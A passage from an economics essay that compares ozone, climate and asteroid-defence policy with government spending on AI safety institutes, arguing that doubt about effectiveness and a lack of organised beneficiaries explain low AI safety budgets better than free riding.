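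Industry mattered as well. DuPont, the leading American producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, when it was making progress on substitutes it could sell. Britain opposed strict controls for years, under the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. Britain also stood to benefit from fewer skin cancers, so its position is hard to explain by the national benefit alone. The company's influence seems a better explanation, since it had a great deal to lose from controls.

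The treaty addressed free riding directly. It restricted trade with countries that did not join, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and led to a fund for them that began with about $400 million. Sunstein reports that 183 countries had ratified it and that emissions had fallen by more than 95 percent.

### Kyoto and the limits of acting alone on climate

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer to put its cost to the United States at $325 billion in 1990 dollars. Americans would gain $12 billion if every party complied and roughly nothing if the United States complied alone. The treaty set no limits for China or India, and Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

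The United States could have had reasons other than free riding to stay out. On the same figures, the treaty would have cost the world $338 billion and brought $96 billion in benefits, so even a government that cared equally about everyone might have rejected it. The United States would also have borne 96 percent of the cost and received an eighth of the benefit. Several countries that accepted targets gave up little. Russia, for example, promised not to exceed its 1990 level of emissions when its emissions had already fallen 30 percent below that level.

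Others dispute both the figures and the comparison. Guzman (2009), in *Climate Change and U.S. Interests*, counts a wider range of harms and concludes that the United States would be better off paying the full cost of reducing its climate damage than letting the world carry on as before. Magraw (2008), then head of the Center for International Environmental Law, replied to Sunstein that climate change results from far more activities than ozone loss does and needs a much wider range of remedies. Almost every industry burns fuel, whereas a handful of companies made CFCs.

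A country has some reason to cut emissions alone, but not enough to make every cut that is worthwhile for the world. The EPA estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage worldwide. American officials once used a domestic share of 7 to 23 percent, which would mean $13 to $44 of damage to Americans. A government counting only that damage would pay for insulation that saves a tonne for $10, but would refuse a measure that saves a tonne for $100, even though it would prevent $190 of damage worldwide.

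Suppose that every country cut its carbon dioxide emissions only as far as its own benefit justified. Suppose also that the cost of cutting one more tonne rises in proportion to the amount already cut, and that climate damage falls on countries in proportion to GDP. Each country's share of world GDP would then be the fraction it made of the cuts it would make if it counted the benefit to the whole world. China emits nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide and has about 17 percent of its GDP. The United States emits about an eighth and has 26 percent. Weighting each country's fraction by its emissions gives a rough total of about a tenth of the cuts that would be best for the world.

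Countries have often done more for domestic reasons, such as cleaner air, smaller fuel imports, or a profitable export industry. China became the largest maker of solar panels for reasons other than protecting the world's climate, and its cheap panels have made it easier for every country to cut emissions.

### Asteroid defence

Finding and deflecting asteroids is the standard example of a best-shot good, and the United States has paid for most of this work. NASA's planetary defence budget has been roughly $150 million to $300 million a year since 2021, and NASA-funded surveys have found more than nine in ten of the known near-Earth asteroids. Its DART spacecraft, which changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, cost about $325 million, and its NEO Surveyor telescope should cost about $1.2 billion. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, sent to inspect the asteroid that DART hit, cost €363 million.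 The United States is paying for about four-fifths of the total cost of these three missions. China is also planning a deflection test but has not published a comparable budget.

The first asteroid searches were worth far more to the United States alone than they cost. In the 1990s astronomers thought an impact big enough to kill a quarter of humanity happened about once in 500,000 years. That averages nearly 3,000 deaths a year, about 130 of them American. At $7 million per life, preventing the American deaths would have been worth over $900 million a year, while NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search. By about 2010 astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the asteroids a kilometre or more across, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

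NASA's larger asteroid budget today is harder to justify in the same way. The US National Research Council estimated in 2010 that asteroids would kill an average of 91 people a year, almost all of them in very rare disasters. The American share is about four deaths a year, worth $52 million at $13.7 million each. NASA spends several times that. Counting property damage and the value of the science would narrow the gap, but the United States seems to be paying more than its own expected deaths would justify.

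Politicians have other reasons to like the programme. It supports NASA laboratories and contractors, costs no industry money, and is popular with voters. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, far more than said the same of sending people to the Moon. Support has had its limits, though. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids over 140 metres across by 2020, but NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin because the money came late.

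### Government spending on AI safety

No country publishes its total spending on preventing an AI catastrophe. The most comparable figures are the sums governments set aside when they created public AI safety bodies in 2023 and 2024. The last column shows what each country would pay if countries split the cost of a $1 billion-a-year programme in proportion to population.

| | Launch funding | Per head | Head-count share of $1 billion a year |
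|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, AI Safety Institute | £100 million (about $127 million) | $1.80 | $8 million |
| European Union, AI Office | €46.5 million (about $50 million) | $0.11 | $54 million |
| United States, AI Safety Institute | up to $10 million | $0.03 | $42 million |
| China | not published | – | $170 million |

The theory predicts almost the reverse, because Britain gains the least of these four from a safer world and so should leave the work to the others. Yet Britain committed about sixty times as much per person as the United States. Its launch funding would cover its share of the billion-dollar programme for fifteen years, while the American funding would cover the US share for three months.

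The three bodies do different jobs, which accounts for some of the gap. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models and pays for research, including work on crime and cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator, and its budget also covers enforcement unrelated to catastrophe. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is only one of several agencies that fund relevant work. The National Science Foundation awarded about $11 million for safe AI systems in 2023, and military research agencies fund work on AI reliability, though nobody counts that spending separately.

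The figure for China's spending is missing. Its AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, links existing universities and institutes, which pay for safety work out of their general research budgets. China may spend more than the other three, or almost nothing.

American spending would be very low even if the true figure were twenty times the institute's launch funding. It would then be $200 million, or about 57 cents per American, which is a fifth of the $1 billion a year that the hypothetical ten-year AI programme would cost.

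### Why governments spend so little

The first explanation from theory is that countries free ride, and American lawmakers do seem to put little weight on foreigners. Sunstein cites a study that inferred from American laws that the United States values a foreign life at 1/200 of an American one. Counting foreign lives at that rate raises the US share of the benefit, measured by head count, only from 4.2 to 4.7 percent.

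A country that free rides should still spend until the next dollar brings its own people less than a dollar in benefits. On the cautious values used earlier, another $10 million of US spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 65 million. Unless American officials doubt that the money would achieve even that, or expect somebody else to pay for the same work, their government is spending less than its own citizens' interest requires, and free riding can't explain that part of the shortfall.

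The asteroid budget supports the same conclusion. Americans make up 4.2 percent of the people protected from asteroids, the same share as for AI, so the incentive to leave the work to others should be about as strong. Even the superforecasters' 0.73 percent chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 implies about 200,000 expected deaths a year, more than 2,000 times the figure for asteroids. If that estimate were a hundred times too high, AI would still account for more expected deaths, yet NASA's asteroid budget is many times larger than the American institute's.

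Governments have not treated one country's spending on AI safety as a substitute for another's. The United States announced its AI safety institute on the day Britain's first AI safety summit opened in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and several other countries soon set up their own. These governments may have wanted to influence future rules, or simply to be included in the discussions. Either would be a private benefit to the country spending the money, like the benefits that kept NATO's smaller members contributing.

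Disbelief fits the evidence better, and it takes two forms. Some officials doubt the danger. In 1985 European leaders accused the Americans of scare-mongering about ozone. That charge became much harder to sustain after scientists reported a 40 percent loss of ozone over Antarctica. Other officials may accept the danger but doubt that public money would reduce it, as many did with smallpox after the campaign against malaria failed. Nobody can say how much risk another AI laboratory inspection would remove as confidently as astronomers can say how many asteroids a new telescope will find.

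Short political horizons are an obstacle, but probably a smaller one than people often suppose. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. But the Reagan administration backed the Montreal Protocol for benefits that stretched into the twenty-second century, and the smallpox campaign took more than a decade to succeed. Both were cheap, and so is a billion-dollar AI programme, at about $3 a year per American. Many people who worry about AI also expect the danger within years, which should make it easier to persuade a short-sighted politician to act on AI than it was on ozone.

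The last explanation is that hardly anybody has a strong personal reason to press for the spending. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a response to Sunstein's work, argues that a country's total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what its politicians will do. The cases support this. DuPont had substitutes to sell, and NASA had laboratories and contractors to support. Britain, where Imperial Chemical Industries had a market to protect, resisted a treaty that would have protected its own people.

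AI safety has no comparable organised group of beneficiaries, apart from a small research community and the companies that sell testing services. The AI companies that might oppose safety rules are much better organised than the voters who would benefit from them. Officials could also never prove that safety spending had prevented a catastrophe.

Five cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly, and because the Chinese figures are missing, any conclusion is partly about the United States alone. There, doubt about what the money would buy and the lack of anyone pressing for it seem to explain low spending better than free riding does. Free riding could matter more if spending grew. An American government has little to gain by waiting for China when the bill is $10 million a year, but at $100 billion a year Congress would certainly ask why China was not paying half.
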